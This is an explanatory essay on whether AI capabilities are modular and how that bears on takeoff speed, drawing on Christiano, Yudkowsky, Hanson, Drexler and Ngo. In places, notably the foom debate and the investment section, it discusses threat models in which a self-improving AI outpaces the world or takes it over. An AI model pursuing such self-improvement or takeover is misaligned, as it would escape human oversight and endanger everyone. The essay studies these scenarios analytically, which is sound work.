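# Modularity of AI capabilities and the speed of AI takeoff

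## What modularity and takeoff mean

Companies build and sell different AI abilities as separate products. OpenAI and Anthropic are best known for language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while a group of younger firms works on world models, which predict how a physical or virtual scene will change. General AI, often called AGI, would need both kinds of ability and many others. It might arrive when somebody joins a language model to a world model, much as a phone maker combines a camera and a screen from different suppliers. It might arrive gradually, as each kind of model gains the other's skills. Or one training method might produce both sets of skills at once.

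Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to far exceeding human ability or transforming the economy. People may have years to adjust during takeoff if AI gains abilities one by one, but they may not if it gains them together.

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A set of narrow specialists would therefore qualify if together they covered that range of tasks. Cognitive tasks here include a plumber's moment-by-moment judgement about a leak, but not the physical work of fixing it.

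### Capabilities and models

A capability is something an AI system can do to a measurable standard, such as translating a menu or predicting where a thrown ball will land. Capabilities are modular to the degree that people can build, improve and sell them separately. Kitchen appliances are modular, since a better oven doesn't improve the fridge. Languages are less modular, because learning Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. Researchers call this transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

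Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, and usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. A phone keyboard does the same kind of prediction on a small scale when it suggests the next word. A world model predicts how an environment will change, especially in response to actions. For example, if someone pushes a cup over the edge of a table, the model should show it tipping and falling. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) contrasts language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn that of space and time.

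The boundary between language models and world models is not sharp. Some researchers think that a language model picks up a model of the world by learning to predict text, while The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that it more likely picks up a collection of rules of thumb. World-model builders disagree about whether their systems should produce pictures, physical descriptions or actions. Developers also train omni models, which are single models that take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded and which joined the chipmaker AMD in September 2026, calls its latest system, Atlas, an omni model in its *Research & Insights*.

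A central disagreement is how much transfer to expect between such abilities. World Labs argues that a model that can draw a cup from any angle should, in principle, also be able to simulate a push and plan how a hand should pick the cup up, because all these tasks rely on the same knowledge of geometry and physics. The hypothesis is reasonable, but World Labs has a commercial interest in it. Testing it would require training a model on one task and measuring its performance on the others.

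### Jaggedness

AI systems are uneven in ways that people find hard to predict. Jaggedness is this unevenness measured against human abilities, with a system far ahead of people on some tasks and behind them on others. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes now-superseded models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. An essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review describes a maths problem about the number of kiwis a boy picks over three days. The problem includes the detail that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. When researchers from Apple added irrelevant details like this to maths problems in 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse.

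Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks compared with people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, so a result of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3, so that one superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. A model scores zero if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

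Morris and colleagues compare two generations of Google's Gemini on two tests, only to illustrate their method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the expert average on a maths competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, and its index fell to 0.91, so the newer model was both better and more even across the two tests. Two tests are far too few to establish a trend.

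### Three senses of modularity

People who argue about modular AI may be talking about a system's design, about a market, or about skills.

Modularity of design concerns what is inside the system. A robot might have one network for vision and another for planning, with ordinary code passing messages between them. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train one network on the whole task. Modularity of the market concerns what customers can buy separately, regardless of how the system is built. Modularity of skills means that a system's score on one skill does little to predict its score on another. The opposite would be a strong general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

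In people, ability at one thing often predicts ability at similar things. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) argues that this fails for current AI. Jaggedness alone would not show that a model's skills are separate, because the model could be much better at maths than at visual puzzles while both improved together from one generation to the next. In the Gemini example, the visual score rose by 1.49 standard deviations and the maths score by 0.30. The gains were unequal, but both scores rose, which a shared underlying ability would also produce.

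A single network sold as a single product can be modular in its skills without being modular in any other way. It has no parts to swap and no components sold separately, but a round of training may still improve its maths without changing its understanding of images. Several models can also be sold as one product. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, as Ethan Mollick (2025) describes it in *The Shape of AI*, combines an image model with a language-capable AI that directs it. A company can also use the same network to run separate products, such as a coding assistant and a translation service.

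Evidence about one kind of modularity is therefore of little use in judging the others. The venture capitalist Steve Jang, whose firm invests in several of the specialist companies, told AP in June 2026 that the future would hold many types of models rather than one dominant large model. Even if he is right about the market, training on text might still improve a model's grasp of physical scenes, and a single system might soon be able to do what the specialist companies sell.

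### Speed, continuity and impact

"Takeoff" has at least as many meanings as "modularity". AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The group also cites a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

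Measuring takeoff in clock time doesn't show whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, treats speed and continuity as separate properties and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. If AI improved a little each year, as forecasters had predicted, takeoff would be slow and continuous. If its abilities doubled every month and then every week along an equally predictable curve, takeoff would be very fast but still continuous. Takeoff would be slow and discontinuous if progress stalled for years between breakthroughs that nobody foresaw, and fast and discontinuous if a sudden breakthrough set off further leaps within days.

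In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett measures the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace, a method borrowed from the researcher Katja Grace. An advance that would have taken thirty years is a thirty-year discontinuity. Barnett acknowledges that the answer depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Technology moved much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster working from eighteenth-century trends would have missed the industrial revolution altogether.

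Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, which concerns their effects on the economy and society. Davidson's main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work would be profitable and would take under a year. One measure of impact takeoff is the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

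AI's impact on the world could be slower or more sudden than the growth in its capabilities. Regulation and caution could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces for decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff had a slow impact. Or the same barriers could hold until AI became powerful enough to get round them, and the impact would then be more sudden than the growth in capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a version of this second case in which AI's cognitive ability climbs rapidly but smoothly for several years while physical technology barely changes. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or less, which would seem sudden to everyone except the people inside an AI company who had seen the steady progress beforehand.

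### Christiano's economic test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known attempt to define "slow takeoff" precisely. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, any growing economy would qualify, because output also doubles over a four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

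World output grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still include several years of growth at more than six times the present rate.

Davidson restates the idea as the ratio of one doubling time to the next, and counts ratios of 2 or less as slow and 4 or more as fast. By Davidson's figures, the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and every later doubling had a ratio of less than 2. An economy that went straight from doubling every 23 years to doubling every year would have a ratio of 23. If output never doubles within a year, the test does not apply, and Barnett calls that outcome "no takeoff".

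"Continuous takeoff" is a safer term than "slow takeoff", which misleads people because the disagreement is mostly about what happens before very powerful AI exists. Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, thinks weaker systems will have changed the world radically by then, because a cruder version of a technology usually comes first and is nearly as useful. On the fast view, life looks fairly ordinary until one project pulls far ahead. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff could even finish at an earlier date, because developers would have useful AI all the way along and could use it to build the next AI.

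Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent defender of the fast view, rejects both the framing and the test in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky objects that "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Measured from the present day, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later. Yudkowsky also expects world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI abruptly kills everyone, so economic statistics would give no warning. The objection about dates is fair, and the claim needs a stated reference point. The second objection identifies a limit of the test, which measures impact and can therefore miss a takeoff in capabilities that doesn't affect the economy until the end.

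### How modularity might affect takeoff

Uneven capabilities could make takeoff longer or more abrupt, depending on how abilities combine into useful work. Suppose a job has ten parts and AI masters one part a year. If each part is worth something alone, AI's contribution rises by a tenth a year for a decade, slowly enough for the gains to become visible in the economy along the way. If the job is worthless until all ten parts work, AI contributes nothing until the tenth year, when it delivers the job's full value. The missing part is then a bottleneck, a weak capability that limits the value of all the others.

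Mollick gives examples of both patterns. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about twelve work-years. The AI could not email scientists for unpublished data or open supplementary files. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to cover them, so the AI provided part of the value early and people supplied the rest. With slide presentations, most of the improvement came at once. Language models had been able to summarise a topic for a presentation for over a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. The quality jumped once image generation was good enough to draw a whole slide. Slides are too small a case to predict what will happen to the world economy, but the mechanism would be the same if the missing piece were long-term memory or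 physical skill.

Commercial pressure could also push either way. Money may go to whatever sells now instead of to research on general ability. Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found the world-model company Overworld, told AP that fundamental research on language models was essentially finished and "Now it's just applications." He had just committed his career to the alternative, which gave him a stake in that view. But sales of applications can also pay for research, and investors have funded Castricato's company too. Companies also have a direct reason to work on their products' worst weaknesses. Mollick points to mathematics, which improved quickly once it had become an obvious barrier. If customers' complaints decide which weakness gets attention, companies will fix the profitable ones early, and the last gap to close could be an ability that general AI needs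 but few customers have yet asked for.

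## Theory: is general AI built from separate parts?

AI capabilities can arrive one at a time only if general intelligence is made of parts that are useful on their own. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most of it depends on a few deep ideas, so whoever finds them gets nearly every capability at once. The two debated this in blog posts in late 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

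"Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself until, within weeks or even hours, it far outstrips everything else. Hanson mainly doubted that this could happen in one place. In his later description of the scenario, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a small team with very few resources finds one big improvement to its AI's architecture, the basic design by which the system learns and reasons. The improved AI helps the team find several more, and soon the team and the AI together are better at innovation, or at theft, than the rest of the world combined.

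### Many small pieces or a few deep ideas

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

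Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because too little of what the team produced improved its ability to produce more. A computer mouse doesn't make anyone's brain work better, but an AI could redesign its own way of thinking. He compared the difference to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more and keeps growing if the average is 1.0006. Hanson replied that anyone can get explosive growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth.

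They disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project in which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and colleagues wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand for computers to use. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so the bottleneck is content, not architecture. Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, one team could not leap ahead with a clever new design alone, because it would still lack the content.

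Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing about the world. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but almost everything in Cyc would turn into relations between meaningless labels. Hanson answered that swapping all the words a person hears would also ruin that person's ability to converse. Language models have since weakened Yudkowsky's test, because they receive words as arbitrary numbers and still learn a great deal from the patterns in which those numbers occur, although they need vast amounts of text.

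In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised the city, yet nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Someone with a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better one and profit enormously from the land. Nobody worries about this, because cities work well when people get many interdependent details right. Hanson expected minds, like cities, to improve gradually.

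Yudkowsky's counterexample was chemistry. Alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid, and the work became much easier once scientists understood the underlying chemistry. Yudkowsky thought intelligence looked like a mass of details only because people didn't understand it yet. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects his statements on the subject, includes the claim that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. Hanson granted that insights matter, but asked how often they occur and how many were still needed for AI.

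Human evolution seems to support Yudkowsky's view. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes, and evolution had little time to produce that difference, so a small change in brain design may have had very large effects. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. If it had been, it might have produced slightly worse scientists with much smaller brains. The second, which is closer to Hanson's view, is that people may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence, since a human who had to rediscover everything alone would not get far.

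Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected developers to build AI the way they did. Hanson wrote in 2008 that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky insisted on not using neural networks and criticised people who hoped to build an intelligence without understanding how it works. Language model developers later fed enormous amounts of text into neural networks that nobody fully understands. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that scores the two men's predictions, reads Hanson's model as implying that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering.

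Hanson was closer to right about content. He told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to find a way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on human writing does that. But he wrongly thought it plausible that people would have to write out the content piece by piece.

### Whether AI systems can share what they learn

Even if intelligence consists of many small pieces, one project could still pull ahead if other projects couldn't reuse the pieces it developed. Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. Two AIs of different designs that see an apple for the first time will each form a concept of it, but in effect store it in different languages. The builder of a third AI would find it easier to show that AI some apples than to import either concept.

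Hanson thought this was typical of a young field and would not last. New technologies start out in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on a few standard designs. Everyone who follows a standard can use the others' improvements, and those who work alone fall behind. Academic researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, but companies selling software have reasons to care about it.

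Hanson returned to the question after AI's successes at the board game Go, which Yudkowsky had taken as support for his own side. *How different AGI software*, Hanson's summary of that exchange, compares products with countries. A small team working in secret can sometimes make a much better washing machine, but a country that shut out foreign ideas would greatly harm itself. A Go program has the range of a product, while human-level AI would have to be competent at almost every mental task in an economy, a range closer to a country's. Hanson therefore expected a great many teams to build it. He said he would change his mind if data showed that some kinds of AI software get larger and more general gains from single innovations than other software does.

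The comparison between an AI and a country works only if an AI's broad abilities have to come from many separate innovations, as a country's do. If one training method can produce them, a single team could build an AI with a country's range of abilities.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the most detailed version of the modular view. Drexler objected that people writing about superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed looking instead at how people develop AI and what they use it for, and he called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

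The basic unit is a service. In a 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a particular job with a limited result, within fixed limits on time and resources. This definition limits the task but not the knowledge it may require. A superhuman translator would be a service because its job would end with the translation, even if it needed to know a great deal about engineering and history to translate a bridge inspector's report.

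Making an AI service involves a series of tasks. Researchers choose a problem, decide what range of solutions to search, write down an objective, and run an optimisation method to find a system that meets it. AI services can take over these tasks one by one. Once they do most of them, better services produce better building blocks for AI, which in turn produce better services. Drexler describes this as AI technology improving itself across many systems, without any single system having to rewrite its own code.

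The services are "comprehensive" because some of them can create new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to schedule its operating theatres and no existing service can do it. A service that creates other services could train a new model or join an existing forecasting service to a planning service. The collection can then handle any task for which it can produce a service. This makes the collection generally intelligent, even though no single service has to be.

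CAIS is modular, but takeoff could still be fast. Drexler argues that automating AI research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that people could supervise the process from outside the main research loop without slowing it down. In Shah's account, the explosion would happen before anyone built a single powerful agent. Modular design would therefore affect who has advanced AI, and in what form, more than how fast takeoff happens. Drexler's argument depends on most valuable work being divisible into bounded tasks, and on the combined services doing that work about as well as a single system could.

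### Whether a single system would do better

Shah thinks the lesson of deep learning is that end-to-end training beats structured approaches wherever it is possible. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and in 2019 it seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah still expected separate AI services to come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power, but expected a single general agent to then overtake them at most tasks. Drexler thinks end-to-end training is powerful but limited in scope, and that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine focused ones.

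In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that combining separate services might not work because many complex tasks don't split neatly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression changed as the writing went on. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass such an impression to a service for writing essays.

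Ngo adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an engineer both have to read documents, notice contradictions and plan ahead. If many services need the same faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build one system that has them all. Some system would also have to choose and combine the services for each new job. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and might end up as the general agent that the services were supposed to replace.

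Ngo allows that AI could have parts but objects to requiring that people be able to specify or understand their roles, because people aren't clever enough to know how best to divide up thinking. A network might develop internal parts during training, like the lobes of the brain, without any of them being something a company could sell. Ngo also agrees with Drexler about the early stages. AI could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as lawyers do. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously before anyone built a single superhuman system.

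The length of the services stage is less clear. Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, asked why somebody wouldn't combine the services into a general agent as soon as they could. Drexler expects a delay because he thinks such an agent needs conceptual breakthroughs. Wei Dai asked why those breakthroughs would come later than the ones that advanced services need. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-range planning is a harder kind of problem, but couldn't say exactly why. Without a better answer, there is little reason to count on a long interval between good services and a unified agent.

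The writer Peter McCluskey was mildly persuaded by Drexler but worried about delays. If people had to break the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and check each one, they might get the cure hours or months later than a unified agent would deliver it. That delay could tempt someone to use the agent. He also noted that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but seems to matter less in machine learning.

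Hanson replied to all three critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He thought they were repeating an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected firms to merge until a few giants ran everything, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists study this as a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Making it is better when it has to fit closely with the firm's other decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. A carmaker might design its own engines, because every change to the engine affects the rest of the car, but buy its tyres from another firm. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient.

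On this view, some AI tasks would clump together and many would stay separate. Hanson added that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider range would need even more.

The reply is right that combining isn't always better, but it doesn't refute Shah or Ngo. By the same economics, units should be large where their parts are hard to coordinate, and Shah and Ngo say this is true of thinking. Firms also get harder to manage as they grow, because a manager can keep track of only so many departments. A neural network may not have this problem, since learning chemistry wouldn't necessarily make it worse at law.

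### The missing gear

Drexler and Hanson both assume that partial systems are worth having. According to the missing-gear argument, they are not, because AI is like a machine that barely works until the last gear is in place.

*Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear from a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough that separates ordinary AI from general intelligence. A missing gear can be small and easy to make. In a looser version of the idea, the payoff threshold, AI improves smoothly until it crosses some line and becomes much more useful. For example, a slight improvement might take an AI from being no help with AI research to automating one important part of it. The first project to reach that level could pull away from the others even if it was only days ahead.

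The clearest example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, points out that getting 99% of the way there would presumably give far less than 99% of the abilities. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Wright brothers, whose prototypes were worth little until they had a working aeroplane. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* applies the idea to self-improvement, describing some AI systems that can make only a few improvements to their successors before progress stops, and others that can keep going.

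Differences between people offer some support. John von Neumann was one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, yet his brain must have been built much like an ordinary professor's. Wei Dai infers that a few adjustments to an AI's design might produce a similarly large improvement, and that a small project could find them first. But Yudkowsky concedes that evolution cannot literally have been one missing part away from human intelligence, because every one of our ancestors needed a working brain. The human case is therefore stronger evidence that small changes can have large effects than that a nearly complete mind is useless.

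The size of the last step also depends on how many steps remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts perhaps three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-built knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and about ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. The last breakthrough could be a large jump if general AI needs no more than two new paradigms and nine new breakthroughs, but if it needs a hundred breakthroughs, the last will probably be a small improvement on something already very capable. These numbers are only rough, since the project had not settled on what counts as a breakthrough.

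AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt payoff thresholds. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would know this and spend heavily to reach that speed, perhaps until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because they were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in power per dollar.

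People can also stand in for missing parts. Computers could find the best route long before they could drive, and this was useful because human drivers could follow their directions. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, in any technology, of a single advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

The argument about guns assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. *Missing gear for intelligence* raises this as an open question about AI Impacts' reasoning. Developers who don't know which ability is holding everything back can't spend in proportion to its value, and they may find it by accident. The argument about drivers is harder to rebut, but it applies only where people can keep up with the machine. A person can check an AI's legal brief, but can't usefully take over one step in a process that a machine repeats a thousand times a second.

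### One general ability or a box of tools

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has argued that many AI abilities will arrive together. Humans didn't evolve separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science. Evolution selected for other skills, and these came as by-products. Bensinger therefore expects AI to reach human level in chemistry and mechanical engineering at more or less the same time, possibly with few useful products before then. He expects general reasoning to require many insights, but to work as a single ability once they are in place.

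One reply compares the mind to a toolbox. A toolbox is modular, but it contains tools like a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each of which does a small part of many different jobs. It has no single tool for building wardrobes or another for building chests of drawers. The brain could be modular in the same way, with chemistry and engineering drawing on different combinations of the same specialised parts. If so, the lack of a chemistry module in humans would not be evidence for or against modularity.

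The toolbox analogy is a good answer to the claim that intelligence must be one thing, but it doesn't show that abilities will arrive gradually. Suppose there are twenty tools, and each job needs a different set of five. Someone with ten of the tools can do fewer than 2% of the possible jobs. The figure is 19% with fifteen tools and 55% with eighteen, and the twentieth tool alone raises it from 75% to 100%. Even if the tools arrive at a steady rate, most of the jobs become possible near the end. A helper who owned the missing tools would make the increase more gradual, as human workers do for AI.

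Shared tools also make it hard to infer how a mind works from its test scores. Hanson points out that if most tasks use many modules, people who do well on one task will tend to do well on others, even if the quality of each module varies independently. A mind made entirely of separate parts could therefore still produce a general factor in test scores.

Companies already sell many useful AI products, which is evidence against Bensinger's suggestion that there might be few on the way to general AI. The record so far is weaker evidence about whether abilities will converge later. The gap between Gemini's scores in maths and visual puzzles, for example, would be unsurprising if the model had the tools for one but still lacked a tool for the other.

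### How foundation models changed the argument

Drexler published his report in January 2019, shortly before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Developers soon found it more effective to train one large model (a foundation model) on very broad data, then adapt it to particular tasks with a little extra training (fine-tuning).

A 2023 critique of CAIS used invented costs to show why this matters. If automating each kind of task, such as translating or driving, cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the most profitable task first and work slowly down the list. But if it cost $999 billion to build a general model and $1 billion to adapt it to each task, a company that had spent $999 billion would have automated nothing, and another $10 billion would automate ten tasks that would have cost $10 trillion to automate separately. Most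 of the progress would come at once, the opposite of what Hanson predicted, even though no AI had taken over the world or rewritten itself.

Real models have become general more gradually. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general again. The critique's guess was that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation, and that the lower end would mean a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Some specialisation would still survive, because large general models are expensive to run. A company might shrink a model that only has to translate, but keep the full breadth of one that has to run a business.

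Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023 and thought that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Developers were adapting one general technology to translation, medical answers, coding and many other uses, which he took as evidence that general ability makes specialised services easier to build. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex, but he didn't think they had refuted it. He still expected practical systems to combine several models.

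Foundation models also offer a way around the barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky saw. Developers can copy a whole network and adapt it, so they don't have to translate one AI's concept of an apple into another's format. Hanson was right that developers would find ways to build on each other's work, but they share large general models rather than collections of small parts.

Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up best, at least for work that people do with text, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond that. In the invented example, the general model accounts for 99.9% of the cost of automating the first task, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that figure. If the shared portion is nearly as large for physical skills, a company with a good language model has already paid for most of a good world model. But the company will have to pay most of that cost again if predicting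 a falling cup uses little of what a network learns from text. Analogies to cities, firms, toolboxes and human brains can make either answer seem natural, but they don't show how much machinery two skills share inside a neural network.

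## Theory: do markets speed or slow general progress?

Somebody has to pay to develop AI skills, however much the skills have in common, and companies mostly pay for what they expect to sell. People disagree about whether this speeds or slows progress toward general AI, and whether it makes takeoff smoother.

### Investment and the easy gains

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano bases his case for a smooth takeoff on a general claim about inventions. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out how to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. He adds that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be almost as valuable, so investors would put a lot of money into it and their engineers would make the easy improvements. He concludes that whoever first builds an AI that can transform the world will be competing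 with a huge industry and will find few easy gains left.

Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to build an AI capable of taking over the world. On this view, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to build an AI that transformed the economy but couldn't take over the world, and would have made extraordinary profits for those six months. Only very careless investors would have missed that opportunity.

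In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected trillions by the time AI was seriously automating its own development. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in one year. His argument therefore rests partly on a forecast that investors will spend early enough to prevent surprises.

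Progress in the board game Go jumped when a large company began working on it. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Then the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo and a stronger successor, which was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put Go 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years after allowing for extra computing power and a rating method that overstated the gain. He explained the jump by saying that individual programmers had set the earlier records, so a large laboratory found many easy improvements still to be made. Yudkowsky replied that the past always looks predictable afterwards, and that he couldn't recall anyone in AI saying a year ahead that the Go champions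 were about to lose.

Christiano's explanation is plausible, but it implies that heavy investment prevents jumps only in the capabilities that receive it. If capabilities are modular, total spending on AI can be enormous while some capabilities get almost nothing. The last capability that general AI needs might then be more like Go in 2012 than like a mature industry, and could still improve in a jump.

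Yudkowsky attacked the premise that a slightly worse version is nearly as valuable. He noted that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slower versions of their aeroplane, and asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with 10% of Amazon's value. Christiano answered that the first working aeroplane wasn't important either, because engineers had to make it much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry with many competitors. This reply suits manufactured machines, but software spreads faster. A program that starts working on Monday can run on every suitable computer by Tuesday, so less time passes between the first version that works and the first version that matters.

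Yudkowsky also doubted that investors notice things in time. In September 2021, markets fell over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He thought traders had also been slow to react to Covid and to problems in the mortgage market. Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down 2.5% in the two weeks before it dropped another 1.5%, so traders had not missed the news entirely. A delay of a few weeks barely weakens an argument about years of investment. The mortgage market is a better example for Yudkowsky, because investors misjudged it for years.

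His other objection was that governments and institutions might not let people use weaker AI. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless on existing roads, although a new city built around such cars might do very well. If weak AI can't earn money, it can't attract the investment that is supposed to make progress gradual. Christiano replied that companies could still use it to make factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the discussion, added logistics and research, where there are few regulators and no customers to deal with.

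Yudkowsky accepted that software was relatively unregulated. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve gradually, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and then roughly doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two, so either outcome would be only weak evidence for his theory.

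Barriers to use can still cause a jump, as Christiano acknowledges. If people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, and that later changes, he thinks a very fast takeoff is likely because improvements would have piled up in the meantime. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Whether products starve research

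Go programs improved slowly for decades because hardly anyone paid for them. Some critics of the AI industry think the research that general AI needs is now similarly short of funding. They assume that general AI requires discoveries beyond language models, and that money and talented people are scarce and go wherever the sales are. On these assumptions, selling language models delays general AI, even while the products get better.

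François Chollet created the programming toolkit Keras and the ARC puzzles, a test on which memorised answers don't help. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said this was because OpenAI had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and because hype about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He also said that about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

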